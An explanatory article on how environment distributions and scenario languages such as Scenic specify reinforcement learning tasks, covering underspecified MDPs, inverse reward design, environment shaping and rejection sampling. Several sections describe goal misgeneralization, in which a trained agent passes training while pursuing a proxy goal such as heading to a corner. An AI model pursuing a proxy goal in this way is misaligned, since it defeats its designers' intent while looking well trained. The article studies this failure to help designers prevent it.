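# Scenario and environment description languages for reinforcement learning: how the distribution of training tasks specifies the task

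## Tasks as families of environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, with success measured by a number called the reward. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and language models. They usually train on a large collection of situations rather than a single fixed one, and someone has to specify that collection, for example in a program that places cars on a road or a file that lays out a dungeon. Scenario and environment description languages are notations for writing these specifications. A description fixes some features of a situation and leaves others to chance, and software then draws concrete situations from it for training or testing.

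### One maze

A mouse looking for one piece of cheese in a maze is a simple example of a reinforcement learning task. The mouse is the agent, which makes the decisions. The state is everything true of the maze at a given moment, including where the mouse, the walls and the cheese are. The actions are steps up, down, left and right. The reward is +1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

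A policy is the agent's rule of behavior. For each state it gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward on step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese reached on the third step is worth 0.81 and cheese reached on the tenth is worth about 0.39, so shorter routes earn higher returns. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, toward actions that led to higher returns.

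A mouse learning to find cheese in a maze gets only a numerical reward, not an instruction to find the cheese. In a single maze, a policy that has memorized the moves "up, up, left" earns the same reward as one that locates the cheese and plans a route to it. Designers who want the mouse to look for the cheese therefore have to vary the maze.

### Many mazes

To describe a maze that varies, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from an underspecified environment. The designer fixes the rules and leaves some features open, such as the positions of the obstacles. These open features are the free parameters. In their general version the parameters may change at every time step (extra forces that push on a simulated robot, for instance) and the agent may see only part of the state. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts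 and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a simpler version, in which the parameters stay put for a whole episode and the agent sees everything. Their underspecified Markov decision process is a list of five things:

$$M = \langle \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{T} \rangle$$

$\Theta$ is the set of possible settings of the free parameters, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states. For a setting $\theta$, the function $\mathcal{I}$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. Choosing $\theta$ sets every free parameter and produces one fully specified maze, called a level. An environment distribution, written $\Lambda$, assigns a probability to each level.

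The list does not include the reward function $R$, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep separate so that they can study several goals in the same environment.

Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$. The usual training objective is the average of this quantity over levels drawn from the distribution:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \sum_{\theta\in\Theta} \Lambda(\theta)\, V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

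Each level's return counts in proportion to $\Lambda(\theta)$, the probability of that level.

Training approximates the average by sampling. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of levels from $\Lambda$, runs the current policy in them, records the rewards and adjusts the policy. A level's probability therefore determines how often the policy trains on it and limits how much it can affect the average. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that fails in every level of a group with a total probability of 1% lowers its average by at most 0.01.

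Once the rules of the maze are in place, people write two inputs to the objective, the reward $R$ and the distribution $\Lambda$. The distribution can easily be the harder one to write. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that learns in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects may lie in heaps, the developer may not know how they usually lie, and listing every arrangement that matters could be impossible. Dennis and colleagues propose letting an algorithm keep choosing the levels, which they call unsupervised environment design. Despite this difficulty, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, see little to no discussion in the field of how environments are written, or by whom.

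Training and testing can use different distributions over the same set of levels. In Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI, a number called the seed determines each level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard protocol, in which researchers train on 200 fixed seeds and test on all seeds, sampling uniformly in both cases. The game and the reward rule stay the same, and only the distribution $\Lambda$ differs.

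The two inputs are not always this separate. In the survey's formalism, the values of the free parameters can affect everything, including the reward, except the set of actions. For example, a level for a self-driving car has to include a destination, which determines which trips earn reward. In such cases, whoever writes the distribution also writes part of the reward.

### Where people write the distribution

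Few projects contain a file labeled "environment distribution". The probabilities sit in whatever document or code produces the levels, and that takes several forms.

- A scenario program describes scenes and what moves in them. In Scenic, a language that Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, built for driving and robotics, a three-line program can ask for one car seen from another, and each car then gets a random position on the road.
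- A level file describes a game map. MiniHack, a toolkit that Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, presents for making tasks out of the dungeon game NetHack, reads text files that can mix fixed and random parts. One example draws the rooms exactly, scatters five random items of food and some traps, and adds gold with a probability of 10%.
- Generator code is an ordinary program that makes random choices and outputs a level, as Procgen's does. Its distribution is whatever the code happens to produce.
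- A table of ranges lists physical or visual quantities with a lower and an upper limit for each, such as the friction of a floor or the mass of a robot's arm. Training draws fresh values for every episode, a method called domain randomization.
- A dataset of tasks is a collection of finished items, and the distribution follows from which items are in it and how often training draws each one.

Datasets are the usual form for language models, where a level is a question or a job to complete. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model to reason with an objective that averages over questions $q$ drawn from a distribution $P(Q)$. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each. Separately written rules rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, with equal weight. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reproduction attempts, states the objective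 in the same form, as the expected reward over a distribution of questions paired with correct answers. Because each question comes with the answer that earns the reward, the dataset contains part of the reward, as with the car's destination.

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment for a language model as four pieces of code. A sampler draws an input, a mapper computes the correct output, a descriptor words the problem for the model, and a verifier checks the model's output against the correct one. The sampler defines the distribution and the verifier determines the reward, so an author can change one without changing the other. The tasks in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) are jobs for an agent that types commands into a computer. Each task is a directory containing an instruction, a starting environment, a reference solution, test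 scripts that record the reward, and a configuration file. No directory contains a probability, so the distribution exists only in the collection as a whole and is easy to overlook.

### One small family, written three ways

Shrink the maze to a corridor of five squares. The mouse (`m`) stands in the middle, and the other four squares hold one piece of cheese (`c`), one wall (`#`) and two stretches of empty floor. The free parameters are the positions of the cheese and the wall. There are twelve ways to place them, and in two of the twelve the wall cuts the mouse off from the cheese. An author who wants only solvable levels can list the other ten:

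```
cheese on square 1:   c.m#.   c.m.#
cheese on square 2:   #cm..   .cm#.   .cm.#
cheese on square 4:   #.mc.   .#mc.   ..mc#
cheese on square 5:   #.m.c   .#m.c
```

If training draws from the list evenly, each level has a probability of 1/10. Readers can see the whole distribution, and an author can make a level more likely by listing it twice. Lists quickly become impractical, though. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use grids of 15 by 15 squares, and there are more than $10^{67}$ ways to make each square either wall or floor, not counting the choice of where to put the cheese.

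The second way is a generator that makes random choices:

```
cheese = random choice from squares 1, 2, 4, 5
wall   = random choice from the remaining squares
         that are not between mouse and cheese
```

This code produces the same ten solvable levels, but with different probabilities. The cheese lands on each of its four squares a quarter of the time. When it is at an end of the corridor, two positions are left for the wall, so each resulting level has a probability of 1/8. When it is next to the mouse, three positions are left, so each level has a probability of 1/12. The cheese is therefore at an end in half of all draws, compared with four in ten for the list. This shift is an unintended result of placing the cheese before the wall, and a reader of the code would have to calculate the probabilities to notice it.

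The third way makes the random choices freely and states the conditions separately:

```
cheese = random choice from squares 1, 2, 4, 5
wall   = random choice from squares 1, 2, 4, 5
require: wall and cheese are on different squares
require: the mouse can reach the cheese
```

The two choices give sixteen equally likely combinations. The program discards the six that break a requirement, and the remaining ten are still equally likely. Fremont and colleagues define Scenic's `require` statement in the same way. The system discards every run that violates a requirement and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 but required to exceed 0.5 is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. This method wastes work, since the program here discards an average of six draws in sixteen, and one with tight constraints on a large scene could discard nearly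 all of its draws.

### What a dedicated language adds, and what it costs

All three versions could be written in a few lines of Python, and most environments are ordinary code. In the common practice that Soemers and colleagues describe, a programmer writes one function that resets the environment to a starting state and another that carries out each step. The step function usually generates the next state without writing out the probabilities. As with the corridor generator, one can learn the distribution only by working through the code or sampling from it.

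A dedicated language can make more of this explicit. If `require` always means "discard and rescale", a reader can work out the corridor's distribution from four lines. Constraints also make descriptions easier to reuse, because an author can narrow someone else's scenario by adding a condition without editing the original. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also titled *Scenic*, considered building their system as a library in an existing language. They chose new syntax because it made programs clearer and shorter, and because restricting what a program may contain allowed faster sampling methods that would not work for arbitrary code.

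There is less evidence than one might expect that description languages are easy to read. Soemers and colleagues list readability as an assumption. Their best example is Ludii, a system for describing board games. Its library holds more than 1,400 games, some by designers with little or no programming experience. But a special notation can be as hard to read as code. In their counterexample, the logic-based Stanford Game Description Language, long files make mistakes likely.

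Description languages also need software that turns descriptions into running simulations. Soemers and colleagues conclude that building it makes sense only for a set of environments, not for a single one. Scenic needs a small library of object types and an interface for each simulator it works with. Its 2018 version also doesn't allow branching on a random value, so a program can't include "if it is raining, add a second car" when the rain is random. Defaults keep descriptions short, but they leave part of the distribution in a library that the description's author may never have read. For example, Ludii's description of tic-tac-toe omits the rule that players take turns, because turn-taking is the default, and Scenic prevents objects from overlapping by default.

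Fremont and colleagues also treat a scenario program as a specification of the environments in which a system should work correctly with high probability. The corridor example shows why this view might matter for training too. With $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, a policy that walks to the cheese averages a return of 0.96 over the ten listed levels, while one that always walks left averages 0.48, so training favors the first. If we delete the five levels with the cheese on the right, the reward is still +1 for reaching the cheese, but both policies earn the same return in every remaining level, for an average of 0.96. A mouse that had learned to walk left would look perfectly trained until someone put the cheese on the right. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. With the reward held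 fixed, how much does the training distribution determine what an agent learns to pursue and to ignore?

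## How the environment distribution completes the reward function

If the corridor's five right-hand levels are deleted, the original reward for reaching the cheese can be replaced with one that gives +1 for reaching cheese to the left of the mouse's starting square and −1 for reaching cheese to the right, without changing the reward on any step of any remaining episode. No learning algorithm could distinguish the two reward functions, because it would receive the same data from either.

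The rewards don't even have to match number for number. Suppose only that a true goal $R$ and another reward $\tilde R$ have the same best policies in every level that training can draw:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \quad \text{whenever } \Lambda(\theta) > 0$$

If two goals have the same best policies in every level with positive probability, they also have the same best policies for the training average. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in can act differently in each one, so it maximizes the average exactly when it maximizes the return in every level with positive probability. In all other levels, it can do anything without losing training return. The distribution therefore determines which differences between goals can affect the best policy.

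This argument assumes that training reaches the best policy. In practice, two rewards with the same best policies can differ a great deal in how easy they are to learn from. The argument also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a single policy can then be the best in every level, and point out that this fails when part of the level is hidden. A mouse that can't see the cheese needs one policy that compromises between many levels. If the cheese is on the left 70% of the time, the mouse should probably try the left first, so the exact probabilities matter even for a perfect optimizer.

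### Inferring a reward from behavior

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) splits the ambiguity into a harmless part and a part that matters. The harmless part exists because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, never changes the best behavior in any environment. The rest comes from observing the agent in too few environments.

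In their example, an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Square $x$ may be the only rewarding one, or a square $y$ on some of those paths may carry a smaller reward as well. An observer can't tell which until someone moves the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ is also rewarding. In another, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away.

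Amin and Singh also ran simulations on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. They tried 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 on its worst square. An observer who can choose the environments does far better in theory. If the observer can set the effects of every action, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a stronger result for agents whose choices include a known kind of randomness, for which two suitably different environments are typically enough.

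These results are about an observer rather than a trainer, but the observer's and trainer's problems both depend on which rewards have the same best policies in a given set of environments. The results suggest that a few well-chosen levels can separate two goals better than many similar ones.

Small changes in physics can also separate goals that were equivalent in training. If an action on a slippery floor takes a robot to square A or square B with equal probability, raising the reward for landing on A by 1 and lowering the reward for B by 1 leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. On a drier floor, where the robot lands on A nine times in ten, the same change adds 0.8 to the expected reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. Any true reward has others that are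 equivalent to it under the training physics. For the states and actions whose transition probabilities change in deployment, one of these can be found to match any chosen set of expected rewards. The proof requires rewards that depend on where the agent lands. The result matters most for systems that learn a reward from data in simulation and then use it in the real world. If the two environments have very different reachable states, the paper adds, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

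### Levels that separate two goals

Training distributions usually make a kind of level rare rather than excluding it completely. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by what happens to an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal $R$ is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is to reach the corner.

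A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If a mouse is trained only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, it gets the same reward whether it has learned to go to the cheese or to the corner, so training does not discourage it from heading for the corner.

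A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return on the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner qualify. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing, because every policy scores zero on the true goal.

The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training discourages the proxy goal, not whether a cheese-seeking mouse would do badly at reaching corners. When $C$ is above zero, a level falls into neither class if pursuing the proxy goal there loses some reward, but no more than $C$.

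They then describe the change from training to deployment with two numbers, the share $\alpha$ of $C$-distinguishing levels in the training distribution and the larger share $\beta$ in the deployment distribution. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

### How a policy with the wrong goal passes training

Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and count a policy as trained if its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then there is a policy that

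- counts as trained on the true goal,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best deployment return on the true goal.

The proof builds such a policy level by level. In each level, let it do whatever is best for the proxy goal. Where several behaviors are equally good for the proxy goal in a distinguishing level, let it pick one that falls more than $C$ short on the true goal, which exists by definition. In the non-distinguishing levels this policy loses nothing. In the distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its total training loss is therefore at most

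$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon$$

and it passes. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels, which gives the last part of the theorem.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely training levels, and the cheese is away from the corner in 10 of them. Ignoring discounting, a mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so it counts as fully trained if the tolerance is 0.01. A second mouse looks for the cheese everywhere but gets lost in one maze in a hundred, regardless of where the cheese is. It also averages 0.99. If both are then deployed where the cheese is away from the corner in 900 mazes out of 1,000, the second mouse still averages 0.99, but the first drops to 0.1 because it fails whenever the cheese isn't in the corner. Nobody could have predicted this difference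 from the average training return, which was the same for both.

Tightening the tolerance helps only gradually. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the pure corner policy no longer passes, but a mouse that ignores the cheese in five of the ten distinguishing levels still passes. Designers also can't set $\varepsilon$ directly, because it stands for everything that keeps training from being perfect, including the length of training and the limits of the network. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the theorem applies only when $\alpha = 0$, which is the earlier case of levels that training never draws.

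Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find it. The cheese-seeking policy also passes, and which policy the learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they don't model this. They mention other work that tries to influence the bias, for instance by describing the task to the agent in ordinary language. They instead change which levels the agent trains on, and they also prove a guarantee for training that minimizes worst-case regret.

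They assume throughout that the reward reliably distinguishes levels. This is plausible in the cheese example, but less plausible in situations the designer has never thought about, where the written reward may be wrong.

### Inverse reward design

A designer usually tests a reward function in some set of environments and adjusts it until the agent behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the resulting reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but only for the environments the designer had in mind.

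In their model, a vector $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a path $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass and dirt it crosses, and a vector of weights gives the reward for each feature. The designer knows the true weights $w^*$ only implicitly and writes down the proxy weights $\tilde w$. The likelihood of writing $\tilde w$, given the training environment $\tilde M$, is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(b\; \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

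where the expectation is over the paths that an agent optimizing $\tilde w$ would take in $\tilde M$. In words, designers are likely to write a reward to the extent that it leads to truly good behavior in the training environment. The constant $b$ expresses how reliably they manage this. Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood and a prior into a probability distribution over the true weights.

In the Lavaland test case, a designer called Alice programs a robot to cross a grid world to a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which she forgot about. A robot that follows her reward literally gets no penalty for lava, so it may drive straight through it.

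The robot uses the formula to work out how much to trust the weight on lava. No path in the training map crosses lava, so that feature's count is zero, and a true lava weight of either −10 or +10 adds zero to the exponent. Alice's reward is equally likely in both cases, so reading it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. It does change the robot's beliefs about grass, because the training map gave Alice a reason to get the grass weight right.

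To keep the robot out of the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case. They draw a sample of possible reward weights and score each step of a path by the least favorable one. Uncertainty about the reward wouldn't be enough on its own, because a planner that maximizes the average over possible rewards behaves as if the average reward were true.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in four versions of Lavaland. In one, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched on all the training terrain, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Relying on either sensor fits the training map equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw observation values per square. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. All methods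 did much worse when the designer first ran the observations through a classifier that knew only grass, dirt and target, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a giant pot of gold. The method also requires solving planning problems during inference, and they tested it only with rewards that are linear in the features. The robot also has to know which environments the designer had in mind. A scenario program or level generator is a natural record of those environments, provided the designer checked the agent's behavior across the range of levels it produces.

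A single written reward reveals little about what the designer wants, even in the environments she considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking assistant whose owner would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She penalizes price, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight with a layover, adds a penalty for layovers, and gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She never penalizes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one, so it buys a cheaper overnight flight when the next set includes one. Her reward showed only which flight was best in the first set. Mindermann and colleagues have the system ask her to choose between a few candidate rewards, selected so that they lead to different second-best flights. In their simulations, after as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions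 gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) has people write a separate reward for each training environment, then combines these rewards into a distribution over the true reward. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. This fits the Lavaland reasoning, since a feature's weight is close to meaningless if it was written for an environment where that feature never appears, and the method treats it that way.

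### Environment shaping

The training distribution affects not only which goals a trained agent might have but also whether it learns anything useful at all, and engineers often change the distribution to help the agent learn. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "environment shaping" for changing the starting states or dynamics of the training environment instead of adding intermediate rewards. In one task, the agent must pick up an axe and catch a deer, with no resets between attempts. In the shaped version, some of the deer walk toward the agent. Once it has caught those, only deer that run away are left, so the task becomes harder by itself. The reward stays the same throughout, and the agent is tested in the original environment.

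In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) extended the term to all the hand-made choices that make a task learnable, including the reward, and measured what each one contributes. They removed one choice at a time for three simulated robots from a standard benchmark. Without shaping, every episode starts from the same default pose, the goal never changes, episodes end only when time runs out, and the policy sets the motor torques directly. They scored every policy in a fully unshaped environment. Scores are comparable within a column but not between columns.

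| Choice removed in training | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goal states | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |

The robot hand's score fell to zero when it always started from the same state, and also when the shaped reward was removed. The humanoid's score fell more without early termination, which ends an episode when its torso drops too low, than with a plainer reward. Early termination had practically no effect on the four-legged robot in Park and colleagues' figures, although they write that it helped in all three tasks.

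After training with a single goal, the hand scored 141,155, more than three times its fully shaped score. The unshaped test presumably also has just one goal, so this hand trained on exactly what the test contained. A hand that had learned to reach that one goal and ignore its instructions would score just as well. The test therefore has no "distinguishing levels", Abdel Sadek and colleagues' term for levels that would separate reaching that one goal from following instructions. The four-legged robot, by contrast, needed training on varied goals to do well even on one.

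The study measures performance, not which goal an agent has learned, and a score of zero could simply mean that the agent learned nothing. But it does show that the reward can't be tuned in isolation. When Park and colleagues improved one kind of choice at a time, the search got stuck at settings that only changing two or more kinds at once could improve. On the four-legged robot, an automated method that used GPT-4 to write parts of the environment scored 0.986 when it wrote only the reward, slightly above the human design's 0.973, but 0.196 when it wrote both the reward and the observations.

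### Is this just distribution shift?

A skeptic could reasonably ask what is gained by calling the training distribution part of the task's specification, since machine learning already has the term "distribution shift" for cases where systems do worse on data unlike their training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) itself calls goal misgeneralization "a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure".

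Much of this objection is right. Theorem 1 concerns a distribution shift and requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$. If the cheese were also away from the corner in 1% of mazes in deployment, the corner-seeking mouse would still average 0.99, which might be acceptable.

But the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether an agent's goal will fail. That depends on whether the shift adds weight to distinguishing levels, where the corner and the cheese require different routes. If every wall in the maze is repainted, every deployment level is new. The mouse may have trouble seeing, but the same route still leads to both the corner and the cheese. If instead the paint stays the same and the share of levels with displaced cheese rises from 1% to 90%, every deployment level could already have appeared in training, yet the corner-seeking mouse fails in nine out of ten.

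An author can check whether the generator's levels distinguish two candidate goals before there is an agent to test, and without knowing the deployment distribution. The author draws 1,000 levels and counts those in which the goals call for different behavior. Finding none is only mildly reassuring. If the true share were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no such levels about 5% of the time, and by Theorem 1 a share that small may well be within the optimizer's tolerance.

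Sources also disagree about whether "specification" includes the training environment, which affects who has to fix the problem. DeepMind (2022) says goal misgeneralization can happen "even when the AI system is trained with a correct specification", which makes sense if the specification is the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an earlier post from the same company, counted the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that broader usage, the corner-seeking mouse's task was incompletely specified, and the maze designer has something to correct. The broader usage seems more accurate for the shortened corridor, because "misgeneralization" suggests that the training levels identified a single correct way to generalize, when those five levels allowed more than one.

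The specification view has weaknesses too. A level is distinguishing only relative to a particular proxy goal, so the check above works only for proxies that somebody has thought of. Adding the missing levels also helps only if the reward is right in them. If Alice's training map had contained lava but her reward had stayed the same, her robot would have learned to drive through it, unless she had noticed and changed the reward.

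## How a Scenic program defines a distribution of scenes

Scenic programs are short enough to read through, but the text alone rarely settles what distribution they define. The program below, in the notation of Scenic 2, describes a car coming toward the camera:

```
1  model scenic.simulators.gta.model
2  param weather = Uniform('EXTRASUNNY', 'RAIN')
3  ego = Car
4  other = Car offset by (Range(-8, 8), Range(12, 28)),
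5              with viewAngle 30 deg
6  require other can see ego
7  require[0.9] (distance to other) < 20
```

### Line by line

Line 1 loads a world model, a library written for one simulator. This one is for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which Fremont and colleagues used to render street scenes. The library defines where the roads are, which way traffic runs at each point, and what a `Car` is. Scenic itself contains only general geometry.

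Line 2 sets a global parameter, which Scenic passes directly to the simulator. `Uniform` picks each item in a list with equal probability, so half the scenes are sunny and half are rainy. `Range`, in line 4, picks a value uniformly at random from an interval. Scenic's *Distributions Reference* also lists normal distributions, with or without cut-off points.

Line 3 creates a car and makes it the ego. The simulator renders the scene from the ego's position. In a driving test, the ego is usually the car that the system being tested controls. The line gives no position, so the defaults in the `Car` class apply. They place the car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. Its model is one of 13, each equally likely, and its color follows real-world statistics.

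Lines 4 and 5 create a second car. The phrase `offset by` replaces the default position with one measured from the ego, up to 8 m to either side and 12 to 28 m ahead. The default heading still applies, so this car faces along the road wherever it is placed. Such phrases are called specifiers, and an author can write them in any order. If a program places a bus half a meter left of a spot on the curb, the bus's position depends on its width, which depends on its model, so Scenic picks the model first. Scenic reports an error if two specifiers conflict over the same property or if the dependencies are circular.

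Some mistakes produce no error. Scenic measures a bare angle from north, so adding `facing Range(-5, 5) deg` points a car roughly north. To turn the car slightly out of line with its lane instead, the program must also include `relative to roadDirection`. A program can also store a random angle in a variable and apply it to both cars, but the cars then share the same angle in each scene. Writing `resample` around the variable draws a new value for the second car.

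Line 6 is a hard requirement that the ego lie inside the second car's view cone, which line 5 makes 30° wide. Since the second car faces along its lane, this mostly selects oncoming traffic. It also removes every scene with the ego on a straight one-way street, because any car ahead there faces away. Line 3 spreads the ego evenly over all the roads, but line 6 shifts that distribution toward two-way roads, even though it does not set the ego's position directly.

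Line 7 is a soft requirement. Fremont and colleagues define `require[p]` as a hard requirement that applies with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. They suggest using it to ensure that a training set contains enough scenes that meet some condition.

Scenic 2 also enforces three requirements that the program does not state. Objects must lie inside the workspace, must not overlap, and must be visible from the ego. The visibility requirement may affect one of the paper's examples, which places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera. The world model in the paper's appendix gives cars a viewing distance of 30 m. If both apply as printed, Scenic rejects every draw that puts the whole car beyond 30 m, so most of the upper half of the range never appears.

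### From runs to probabilities

To produce a scene, the interpreter executes the program and draws a value for each random expression. Each possible run $\theta$ therefore has a probability $P(\theta)$. After the same discarding and rescaling as in the corridor example, the environment distribution of a program with only hard requirements is

$$\Lambda(\theta) = \begin{cases} P(\theta)\,/\,P(\text{all requirements hold}) & \text{if } \theta \text{ satisfies every requirement} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

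with densities in place of probabilities for continuous quantities. If one surviving run was twice as likely as another before the check, it still is afterward. The distribution of a single feature can change a great deal, though. Take a program in which the ego follows another car:

```
speed = Range(5, 15)      # meters per second
gap   = Range(0, 30)      # meters
require gap >= 2 * speed
```

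At 5 m/s the gap must be at least 10 m, which two draws in three satisfy. At 10 m/s it must be at least 20 m, which one in three satisfies, and at 15 m/s practically none do. In general a run with speed $v$ survives with probability $1 - v/15$. Averaged over all speeds, that is one run in three. Slow runs survive more often, so the mean speed falls:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{\int_5^{15} v\,(15-v)\,dv}{\int_5^{15} (15-v)\,dv} = 8.33 \text{ m/s}$$

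The first line of the program suggests a mean speed of 10, and no later line refers to the distribution of speed. The program draws speed and gap independently, but the requirement also gives them a correlation of 0.5 among the scenes that satisfy it, so scenes with higher speeds tend to have longer gaps.

An author could describe exactly the same set of allowed scenes without any rejections, by drawing one quantity first and fitting the other to it. The probabilities then come out differently:

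| How the program draws the pair | Mean speed | Mean gap | Scenes above 12.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freely, rejecting bad pairs | 8.33 m/s | 23.3 m | 6.3% |
| Speed from 5 to 15, then gap from twice the speed to 30 | 10 m/s | 25 m | 25% |
| Gap from 10 to 30, then speed from 5 to half the gap | 7.5 m/s | 20 m | 3.4% |

An author who cares only that cars keep a safe distance might reasonably pick any of the three without noticing that fast scenes are about seven times as common in the second as in the third.

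Fremont and colleagues state that a soft requirement, written `require[p]`, holds in at least a share $p$ of the scenes, but this depends on when the sampler decides whether to enforce it. Suppose the gap rule above becomes `require[0.9]`. If the sampler decides once per scene and keeps that decision through all retries, the rule holds in 93% of scenes. If it decides again on every attempt, the rule holds in only 83%, because attempts that skip the check are always accepted while checked attempts usually fail.

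### Cutting down the rejections

Discarding runs until one passes is called rejection sampling. If one run in 10,000 passes, a scene takes 10,000 attempts on average. The sampler would never stop if no run could satisfy the requirements.

Fremont and colleagues reduce the waste by removing hopeless positions before drawing anything. They describe four ways to find them:

- If an object must fit inside a region such as the road, its center can't be closer to the region's edge than the object's own smallest radius. The sampler shrinks the region by that much.
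- If two cars must be near each other and face in certain relative directions, the sampler drops any stretch of road with no suitably oriented stretch nearby. A rule that cars must face each other could remove isolated one-way streets in this way.
- If an arrangement has a minimum width, as three lanes of traffic do, narrow stretches survive only where they lie close to another stretch that could hold the rest.
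- If a car must reach a place within time $T$ and can't exceed speed $S$, it must start within a distance $ST$. A car limited to 15 m/s that has to run a red light within 10 seconds can't start more than 150 m from the junction.

Each rule removes only positions that the requirements would have rejected anyway, so pruning does not change the distribution. Scenic's ban on branching on random values helps by keeping the geometry easy to analyze. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, all reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, per scene, and pruning could cut attempts by a factor of three or more.

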